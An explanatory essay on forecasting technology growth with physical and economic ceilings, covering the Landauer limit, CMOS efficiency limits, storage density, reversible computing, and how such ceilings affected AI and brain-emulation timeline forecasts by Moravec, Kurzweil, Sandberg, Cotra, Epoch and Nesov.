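Without successors, the most important input is the probability that the ceiling lies below the target. If that probability is under a quarter, the median stays at 62 years. Between a quarter and a half, the median is 99 years, and above a half there is no median date. With a sharp cap, the ceiling's exact height matters only through this probability, so the forecaster needs much less information than a full range of ceilings. Raising the top ceiling from 10^10 to 10^100 changes nothing, and neither does raising the lowest from 10^4 to 10^5.

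In the scenarios that reach the target, arrival takes between 41 and 99 years, depending on the growth rate. The choice between a sharp cap and a logistic fade hardly matters here. A fade adds −ln(1 − R/C) / ln(1 + g) years, where R is the target, C is the ceiling and g is the annual growth rate. That is less than a year when the target is a tenth of the ceiling, and one doubling time when it is half. The delay becomes long only when the target is very close to the ceiling. At 99% of the ceiling, it is 33 years for a technology with 15% annual growth.

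Growth can start to slow much earlier than it does on a logistic curve. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls by the same amount with each tenfold gain, so with a ceiling 10^7 times the starting level, it has halved by the time the level has risen about 3,000-fold. At 25% initial growth, a millionfold gain then takes 141 years instead of 62. Clock speed stopped rising almost at once, but growth in transistor density has slowed in stages for more than twenty years, so a forecaster should try both kinds of slowdown.

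### The Landauer limit

Some ceilings come from physics alone. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it has one known value. The laws of physics don't let two different states of the world merge into one, so the lost information has to go into the surroundings, where it becomes heat. The minimum is

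E = k × T × ln(2)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Frank (2002), in *Physical Limits of Computing*, gives the energy for one bit as 59.7 millionths of an electronvolt per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, that makes about 18 thousandths of an electronvolt (18 meV), or 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Cooling a computer doesn't reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 3 kelvin, the erasure itself takes a hundredth as much energy as at room temperature, about 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator must use 99 joules to move each joule of heat from 3 kelvin up to 300. The total is therefore exactly the same as at room temperature.

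To use this as a ceiling, a forecaster has to know how many bits a calculation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, starts from an operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one. This erases at least 8 bits, which the note rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about three million times today's figure of about 10^13.

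The millionfold target would fit just under that ceiling, but only if chips could use the minimum possible energy per bit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, expect that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times that minimum. If the same factor applies to every erased bit, the ceiling falls to between 30,000 and 300,000 times today's efficiency, which is below the target.

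### The ceiling for present chips

Ho and colleagues, all three of them at the research institute Epoch, wanted a ceiling for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They divided the energy of one arithmetic operation into two parts:

E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first part is for the transistors, and the second is for charging the wires between them, which earlier estimates had tended to neglect. They found that leakage would probably be negligible by comparison because of finFETs. For every quantity, they set a lowest and a highest plausible value at the limit of the technology. For example, the voltage could be from 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and an operation could take from 30 to 3,000 switches. Then they drew random combinations of values from these ranges.

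The central estimate of the CMOS limit for 16-bit arithmetic is 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, CMOS has a 97% chance of allowing at least a tenfold gain over the H100, a 67% chance of a hundredfold gain and a 16% chance of a thousandfold gain. There is almost no chance of a millionfold gain.

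The model can use these probabilities directly. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) provides a growth rate, though only for AI chips. At 40% a year, a 207-fold gain takes 16 years, so counting from the H100's release in 2022, efficiency would reach the ceiling around 2038. A fivefold error in the ceiling moves that date by only five years. If efficiency instead doubles every 2.6 years, as it did between two recent generations of Nvidia chips, the date is about 2042.

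Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), a set of slides, estimates that less room is left, with conventional CMOS only about ten times away from its ultimate limits. The slides refer to low-level energy efficiency, whereas Ho and colleagues compare a whole processor with an ideal one, so part of the difference between the two estimates may come from overheads that better design could remove. At 40% improvement a year, a tenfold gain takes about seven years.

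An estimate with a range is also easier to check later. Ho and colleagues cite a 2005 prediction that the technology of the time would reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. The prediction had no error range, so they could not tell whether later chips had contradicted it.

### How tightly can bits pack?

The size of molecules limits how densely they can store data. A base pair of DNA holds two bits in roughly a cubic nanometre, so with some room for packing, about one bit per cubic nanometre is a reasonable limit for storage in ordinary molecules. A 2 TB microSD card has a volume of 0.165 cubic centimetres, which could hold ten million times as much data at that density. A millionfold increase is therefore within this limit, and would take 67 years at 23% a year, the growth rate of microSD capacity since 2015.

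Disks have much less room to improve, because they store bits on a surface. At the highest 2025 density, each bit takes up about 300 square nanometres. Shrinking that to one square nanometre would increase capacity only 300-fold, and even that is optimistic for magnetic grains that have to withstand heat. The novelist's petabyte laptop platter needs about 450 times today's capacity. Extending the recent trend gave a date of 2081 for it, but this ceiling rules it out unless manufacturers learn to stack magnetic layers as they did with flash.

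### Factories and power bills

Rising costs can stop growth well before physical limits do. Each machine that prints the finest chip patterns costs more than $100 million, according to *Moore’s Law, past and future*, and only one company makes them. Factory costs have risen about 19% a year, doubling roughly every four years. Suppose a new factory costs 3% of the chip industry's yearly sales, and sales grow 8% a year. At these rates, one factory would cost as much as the whole industry sells in a year after 36 years.

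A limit like this sets the date when growth stops, so faster growth leads to a higher ceiling. In 36 years, a technology improves about 160-fold at 15% a year, 3,400-fold at 25% and 200,000-fold at 40%. A model that draws the growth rate and the ceiling independently will therefore give the wrong probabilities. In this example, none of the three growth rates produces the millionfold gain.

Electricity also limits how cheap computation can become. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If the chip were free, computation would become only 11 times cheaper. If efficiency also rose 207-fold, the electricity for the same computation would cost about $15, making computation roughly 2,300 times cheaper than today. For computation to become a million times cheaper, the price of electricity would also have to fall to less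 than a four-hundredth of its present level.

Economic ceilings are easier to dispute than physical ones. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson criticised a model of brain emulation in which the cost of computing soon reaches a permanent floor. He could accept that physical quantities have limits and that costs will fall more slowly, but found it much harder to believe that costs would permanently stop falling. A forecaster who agrees can let growth continue slowly after the cap. In the worked example, though, growth of 2% a year would take 233 years to produce the last hundredfold gain, which is too long to matter for most plans.

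### Why supposed limits are often loose

In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) reviewed limits on manufacturing, energy, space and algorithms, and asked how closely technology could approach each. Many were too far away to affect practical computers, and engineers had found ways around others.

One of his examples is the Abbe diffraction limit, a formula for the smallest spot that a lens can make with light of a given wavelength. For the 193-nanometre light used to print chips, the formula gives a minimum feature size of about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers still used that light for chip generations from 45 nm down to 14 nm. They lit the mask (the stencil that carries the circuit pattern) from an angle and distorted its shapes so that the blurred image matched the intended circuit. The formula still held, but the limit on feature size was based on the assumption that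 the mask has to look like the circuit.

One of the few reasonably tight limits Markov found concerns parallel computing. Adding processors eventually stops helping because signals travel at a finite speed and processors take up space. Ignoring constant factors, a job that takes T steps on one processor takes at least about T^(1/3) steps on a flat chip of any size and T^(1/4) in a three-dimensional block. For a job of 10^12 steps, that is 10,000 steps on the flat chip and 1,000 in the block. Unlike the limit on printed features, this one applies to any arrangement of processors.

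The model should list the assumptions behind each ceiling. If a ceiling depends on a particular material or design, the model should also include the probability that a successor will raise it. A ceiling that follows from the speed of light doesn't need this probability, because no successor will raise it.

Using a loose limit as the top of the range for the ceiling can distort a forecast, making it far more optimistic without any new evidence about chips. Suppose a forecaster thinks the ceiling is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between 10^3 and 10^12. The chance that it lies below a millionfold gain is 3 in 9, or 33%. If the forecaster extends the range to 10^40, because quantum mechanics allows about that much, the chance drops to 3 in 37, or 8%.

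### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit also has a loophole, because it applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it can use less energy than the limit. Engineers combine reversible computing with adiabatic circuits, which change voltages gradually to recover part of the energy that would otherwise become heat.

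Markov doubted that reversible computing would help soon. Researchers had built superconducting reversible circuits that used less energy than the Landauer limit, but they ran at 4 kelvin and apparently did not scale. Ordinary chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and the circuits that boost signals along them, so even if everything else used no energy, efficiency would rise only 1.7- to 3.3-fold. Adiabatic designs that also recover energy from the wires could do better.

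The British startup Vaire has since built a reversible test chip, Ice River, out of ordinary silicon. Kahn (2025) reported the company's claim that early tests of its components suggested they could halve energy use for many computations, which nobody had independently verified. In the company's own test of the chip, it used around 30% less energy than a conventional chip, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. If their energy efficiency grows 40% a year, conventional AI chips achieve the same saving in about one year. The test matters mainly because the method worked. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River as the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recycles energy, but says the technology is still far from mainstream use.

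Reversible chips save energy by running slowly. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter, so two slow chips can do the work of one fast chip for half the power. But the buyer must buy two chips. At H100 prices, one chip with five years of electricity costs $33,000, while two half-speed chips would cost $61,500. Slowing down saves money only if a chip costs less than half as much as its electricity, which here means less than $1,500, a twentieth of the present price.

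A forecaster could include reversible computing as a possible successor that raises the energy ceiling by a large but unknown factor, after a delay that depends on chip prices. Vaire says on its website that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. The company has an interest in that date, so the model should allow a much wider range of delays.

### Isn't the ceiling just a guess?

Critics can fairly object that the model's results depend on the forecaster's assumptions. In the worked example, a third of the scenarios never reach the target because the forecaster set one of the three ceilings below it. That fraction is no more reliable than the reasons for choosing those ceilings.

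But a pure exponential also depends on a guess about the ceiling. Anyone who uses it to date a millionfold gain assumes that the probability of a ceiling below that level is zero. Zero is a stronger claim than one third, and forecasters who extend a straight line rarely defend it. Even a forecaster who gives such a low ceiling only a 10% chance has to lower the probability of reaching the gain by any given date by a tenth.

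Physics offers some support for the choice of ceilings. Frank argues that fundamental physical theories have held up so well that forecasters can rely on them for many decades, even when they can't name future technologies. He thinks that if a limit is wrong, engineers will most likely discover this by trying to exceed it.

A wrong guess about the ceiling does the most harm when the forecast uses a single fixed number, like the floor prices in the solar forecasts. Using a range of ceilings, each with its own probability, makes a wrong guess much less harmful and lets new data correct it. Suppose growth in the worked example turns out to be 25% a year, and after 41 years the technology passes 10^4 times its starting level without slowing. The forecaster can then rule out the lowest ceiling, so the chance of never reaching the millionfold gain drops from a third to zero, and the remaining wait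 is 21 years.

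## What have such models done in forecasts of AI and brain emulation?

Forecasters of AI and brain emulation first assumed exponential growth without a limit, and later tried models with one. Enough time has passed to check most of their hardware assumptions and some of their other assumptions.

### A brain for a thousand dollars

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computation on the retina, because engineers had already written programs that did part of its work. He judged that a computer needed about a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which makes 10^14 instructions a second, and in 1998 he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations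 a second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about 2023.

In 2023, $1,000 spent on graphics cards bought about 8 × 10^13 operations a second, which nearly matches Moravec's forecast if operations on a specialised chip count as instructions. Kurzweil's forecast was 250 times too high. Closing that gap takes eight doublings, so at one doubling every two to three years, $1,000 of hardware would reach his level between 2039 and 2047. Kurzweil had forecast a level 200 times higher than Moravec's for a similar date because he expected growth to speed up.

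A $1,000 computer can now perform the 10^14 operations a second that Moravec thought a human-level mind would need, but it still doesn't match a person. This is partly because he estimated what it takes to run a mind, and today's AI models must also be trained, which means setting their internal numbers from examples. Nesov (2025) estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. At 10^14 operations a second, that would take more than 6,000 years.

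### From spiking neurons to single molecules

Brain emulation needs no training, because it copies a brain that has already learned. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published a roadmap for it. They didn't know how much detail an emulation needs, so they calculated a date for each level of detail, assuming Moore's law would continue unchanged. The dates below are for a real-time emulation of a human brain on $1 million of hardware.

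| What the emulation simulates | Operations a second | Date on the slower trend | Date on the faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that send spikes | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Substances in the cell's metabolism | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| Where groups of proteins are in the cell | 10^30 | 2119 | 2063 |
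| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

The slower trend comes from ordinary computers, whose performance per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years (43% a year). The faster trend comes from supercomputers, where it grew tenfold every 3.7 years (86% a year). The dates in the two columns are 23 years apart in the first row and 90 years apart in the last. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no date for a quantum-level simulation.

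Prices since then have fallen between the two trends. In 2025, $1 million of graphics cards performed about 9 × 10^16 operations a second at peak speed. That is about 40 times more than the slower trend predicts for that year and 500 times less than the faster one predicts. If operations per dollar grow 40% a year, $1 million would buy enough computing power for the spiking-neuron level in about 2032.

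The date in the last row moves much further. On the faster trend, the single-molecule level was 103 years away in 2008, which implies a required gain of 10^27.8. That gain takes 190 years at 40% a year, which moves the date to 2198, and 287 years at 25% a year, which moves it to 2295.

The electricity required probably rules that row out anyway. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the limit of present transistor technology is 207 times that. At that limit, simulating the electrical activity within neurons would take about 34 megawatts, which a data centre can supply. Simulating proteins would take 340 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Simulating single molecules would take about ninety times the sun's power output. Even at the Landauer limit, it would take almost a thousandth of the sun's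 output, so only reversible computing could make it possible.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded more narrowly that human emulations should be possible before mid-century if simulating electrical activity turned out to be detailed enough. Even their slower trend reaches that level in 2049 with $1 billion instead of $1 million.

### A capped curve that arrives first

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, revisited the timing of brain emulation with a model in which hardware growth levels off. In his model, an emulation needs enough computing power, a project that can pay for it, a scanner with fine enough resolution, and the neuroscience to turn the scan into a working simulation. He generated 100,000 random scenarios, each combining a level of detail for the emulation, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, dates when the scanning and neuroscience would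 be ready, and an S-curve fitted to a random resample of historical hardware data.

| Hardware curve | Median date, if emulation arrives | Middle half of those dates | Scenarios where hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | none |

Oddly, the exponential puts emulation half a century later than the capped curves do. The gap comes from different growth rates, not from the ceiling. A plain exponential has a single growth rate, so the fit settles on the long-run average and misses the faster growth after 2000. An S-curve can follow the recent speed-up and level off afterwards, and many of the fitted curves pass the required level before they flatten. A forecaster who fits both shapes to the same data is therefore also comparing two growth rates.

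The medians also leave out the scenarios in which arrival never happens. Including them moves the median with Koh and Magee's data from 2064 to the early 2070s. With Nordhaus's data there is then no median date, because more than half the scenarios fail. Switching from Koh and Magee's data to Nordhaus's made arrival slightly earlier and failure two and a half times as likely, as we should expect when growth data barely constrain the ceiling.

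Many of the fitted ceilings are also too high to be physically possible. The 90% range for computing power in 2100 covers 37 orders of magnitude. At the top, a dollar buys 3 × 10^52 instructions a second, as many as sixty of Lloyd's one-kilogram ultimate laptops. Even at the median of 7.7 × 10^26, a dollar's worth of hardware would draw about 26 megawatts at the Landauer limit. Sandberg pointed out that his energy scenarios reach this limit from about 2050, but his model leaves out the cost of energy. The share of failures would probably be higher if he had included that cost.

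He warned readers to be very cautious about the results, since they largely combine his own guesses. How often something other than hardware arrives last does not depend on the exact dates. With Koh and Magee's data, hardware was the final obstacle in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Where neuroscience comes last, cheap hardware is already available, so the first successful project could run many copies of an emulation at once.

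### Three S-curves multiplied together

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the capped approach to AI in 2020. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She combined six estimates of the computation required, all based on biology. The smaller ones include the computation a human brain performs during childhood, and the largest is all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* gives the resulting range as 10^24 to 10^50 operations.

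The computation available then depends on how many operations a dollar buys, how much money someone will spend on a single training run, and how efficient the algorithms are. Multiplying the three gives effective compute, which is computation measured in operations at 2020 efficiency. Each input grows exponentially and then levels off. *Transformative AI and Compute* sets out most of her assumptions. The last two columns below show the calculation of what each input would be in 2100.

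| Input | Early growth | Ceiling | 2100 without the ceiling | 2100 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | double every 2.5 years | six orders of magnitude above 2020 | 4 billion times 2020 | 1 million times 2020 |
| Spending on one run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every two years | 1% of the largest economy's yearly output | $2 × 10^20 | about $2 trillion |
| Algorithms | need half the computation every two to three years | one to five orders of magnitude | about 4 billion times better | 10 to 100,000 times better |

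The model needs ceilings. Without one on spending, for example, a single training run in 2100 would cost about 200,000 times the output of the world economy. Together, the three ceilings lower effective compute in 2100 by 16 to 20 orders of magnitude. That is a large part of the 26 orders of magnitude spanned by estimates of the compute required, so the ceilings determine whether effective compute ever reaches the higher estimates.

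According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review of the report, Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The ceilings affect the 2100 figure much more than the 2031 figure. By 2052, operations per dollar would have risen by about four of a possible six orders of magnitude. Spending reaches its ceiling in the early 2040s. After that, growth has to come from cheaper chips and any remaining improvement in algorithms, so each decade adds less to the probability.

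*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* objected that chip prices had recently taken three to four years to halve, and put the chance that she was too optimistic about hardware at 80%. Cotra had seen the slower figure but gave weight to the earlier, faster trend because it had lasted longer and survived several changes of technology. A reader replied that specialised AI chips would improve faster than computers in general. The reader and Cotra have been right so far. Nesov cites an Epoch estimate that computation per dollar grows 39% each year, doubling every 2.1 years.

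Cotra's hardware ceiling is harder to defend. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that, at present electricity prices, computation with today's transistors can become only about 2,300 times cheaper than in 2023. A millionfold gain would need a different technology or far cheaper power. Another reader, who works in the chip industry, calculated that if factory costs keep doubling every four years, by about 2080 a single factory will cost as much as the world economy produces in a year. Cotra's price trend would still be continuing in about 2070.

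The main objection in the same critique was that Cotra had used a single number for each of the three growth rates. Adding uncertainty to the rates would widen the range of dates, and the critic expected it to make them later too. A reader gave what turned out to be the more useful warning, that greater uncertainty should also raise the probability of transformative AI before 2030.

Cotra has since moved her dates earlier. In 2022 she put the chance at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her probability rises by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 but by only 1 point a year over the next decade, which would make sense if the inputs stop growing quickly around 2040. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, she gave a median of 13 years for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave 4 years, and Ege Erdil of Epoch gave 40.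 All three knew the hardware trends well, so their tenfold disagreement must come mainly from something other than those trends.

### Ceilings drawn at random

Epoch AI's interactive model of 2023 has the same structure as Cotra's, but it draws the growth rates and most of the ceilings from probability distributions. If an input would stand at v without a limit and its limit is l, the model sets it to

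l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

This formula puts the input only 5% below its unlimited-growth value when that value is a tenth of the limit. The input reaches 63% of the limit when unlimited growth would have reached the limit, and 95% when unlimited growth would have reached three times the limit.

Epoch let the ceiling on spending range from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. The ceiling on gains from better algorithms has a median of about 160,000-fold and an 80% range from less than 200-fold to a trillionfold. Gains from specialised chip designs stop at 250-fold. Epoch estimated the computation needed by measuring how language models improve with scale and extrapolating to a model whose scientific writing a judge could not easily tell from an expert's.

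The model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The probability rises by 28 percentage points in the twenty years after 2030 but by only six in the fifty years after 2050, because by then most scenarios have either reached transformative AI or come close to their ceilings. With purely exponential growth, every scenario would eventually have reached it.

Until January 2024, Epoch rescaled the results so that the probabilities for this century added up to 100%. This hid the 9% of scenarios in which nothing arrived, and would raise the 57% for 2030 to 63%. Epoch also cautioned that the output was not its overall view and that such models can make very late dates look too likely.

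### When the money stops doubling

Cotra expected spending to hit its ceiling in the 2040s, but more recent forecasts put the slowdown around 2030. Nesov's argument starts from the machines used to train the largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, giving it about 160 times the computing power. That would be growth of 3.55 times a year, of which better chips for the same money account for a factor of only 1.4 a year and bigger budgets account for the rest.

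If budgets grew 2.35-fold a year from the $22 to $28 billion for the Abilene site, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first sum borderline plausible and the second impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stopped growing, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year. It would rise about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold gain would take until about 2050.

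Readers of his post disputed the size of the slowdown:

- Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, which would make a system up to 60% cheaper. Nesov replied that this can happen only once, and saves less than three of the 22 years.
- Chip production would keep expanding even without a boom. One reader expected 30% more chips and 20% better chips each year, or 1.56 times as much computing power. The second 2,000-fold gain then takes 17 years, and Nesov accepted 2045 as a reasonable date.
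- Chip companies pay for research out of chip sales. If sales level off, the 1.4 itself could fall, and the slowdown would be worse than he thought.

Construction times could slow growth even if funding continues. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) starts from the largest AI supercomputer of the time, which drew about 300 megawatts. One ten times larger would require more than a million chips and over a gigawatt of power. The Abilene site needs about two years to reach 1.2 gigawatts, and Meta's planned Hyperion site needs four to five years to pass 1.5 gigawatts. Significantly expanding a chip factory also takes about two years. A company that wants to see what one generation of AI can do before it pays for the next therefore has to wait longer each time.

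Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also predicted that growth in computing power would start to slow in about four years. These forecasts are too recent to score, but construction times allow an early check. If the trend since 2022 continues, the largest training systems of 2028 would draw about 5 gigawatts. If such systems take two years or more to build, they would have to be under construction in 2026.

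### How much did the chips matter?

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She was fairly close on spending and chip prices, but she expected algorithms to improve about 30% a year, and according to Epoch's data they improved about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Alexander says she expected. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

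Cotra's forecast for algorithms rested mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, because nobody could optimise directly for a transformative AI that did not exist yet. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Alexander adds that image recognition was an easy task, and that progress looks slow on easy tasks because researchers have already found the simple improvements.

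Epoch's figures also show that little of the recent growth came from chip prices. The table divides the 10.7-fold annual growth into its factors, using 39% a year for chips. Alexander says the model has to cover twelve orders of magnitude, and the last column shows how long that would take with each source removed in turn. With all three sources, it would take 11.7 years.

| Source of growth | Factor a year | Share of the orders of magnitude | Years needed without it |
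|---|---|---|---|
| More computation per dollar | 1.39 | 14% | 13.5 |
| Larger budgets and longer training runs | 2.6 | 40% | 19.5 |
| Better algorithms | 3.0 | 46% | 21.6 |

If chip prices had not fallen at all, the wait would be less than two years longer. This somewhat understates the importance of falling prices, because cheaper chips encourage spending and researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips. But figures from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also suggest that better hardware accounts for only a small part of the growth in computation. Hardware performance improved 1.35-fold a year, while the computation used in leading models grew 4.2-fold.

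Cotra was nearly right about chips, but her median of 2052 now looks too late to most forecasters. Alexander puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He also reports that John Crox put Epoch's growth figures into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, which moved its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. Kurzweil, by contrast, overestimated hardware by a factor of 250, but his date for human-level AI, 2029, is at the early end of Alexander's range. The assumptions behind Cotra's and Kurzweil's dates have been tested, but the dates themselves have not, because nobody has built such an AI yet.

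Chip prices have little effect on forecast dates in the early 2030s, but they matter for dates in the 2080s, because algorithms and budgets are growing faster and will reach their limits first. Algorithms improving threefold a year would reach Epoch's median ceiling of 160,000-fold in about eleven years. Budgets can grow only until they take up a noticeable share of the economy. Chip prices could fall at the current pace for another 23 years before reaching the 2,300-fold limit set by today's transistors and electricity prices.

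### Flat hardware, rising AI

AI could keep improving even if hardware plateaued. The longest time horizon that METR had measured more than tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, while computation per dollar, at Epoch's rate, grew less than 20%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the current version of the AI Futures Model, which was originally built around METR's measurements and used them to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace human programmers. The dates forecast by its developers moved slightly earlier this year.

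AI could also stall while hardware keeps improving, if training text runs short. Nesov estimated that a model trained as efficiently as possible on the Abilene site would need about 400 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), while a widely used archive of the web held about 240 trillion. Systems in 2028 would need 1,400 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but repeating it 14 times would probably work much worse.

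He was also unsure whether training models to reason step by step gives them new abilities or only brings out ones they already have. At the time, he saw no public evidence that this training kept producing gains at larger scale. The rise in METR's measurements since then makes an early plateau less likely, though it doesn't show which kind of training was responsible.

Even if slower hardware growth does slow AI progress, the effect may be delayed. Developers take a while to learn how to use larger systems, and they can go on improving algorithms with the chips they already have. One of Nesov's readers estimated that if growth in computing power slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. The same reader guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, the rate of algorithmic improvement would take two or three years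 to halve.
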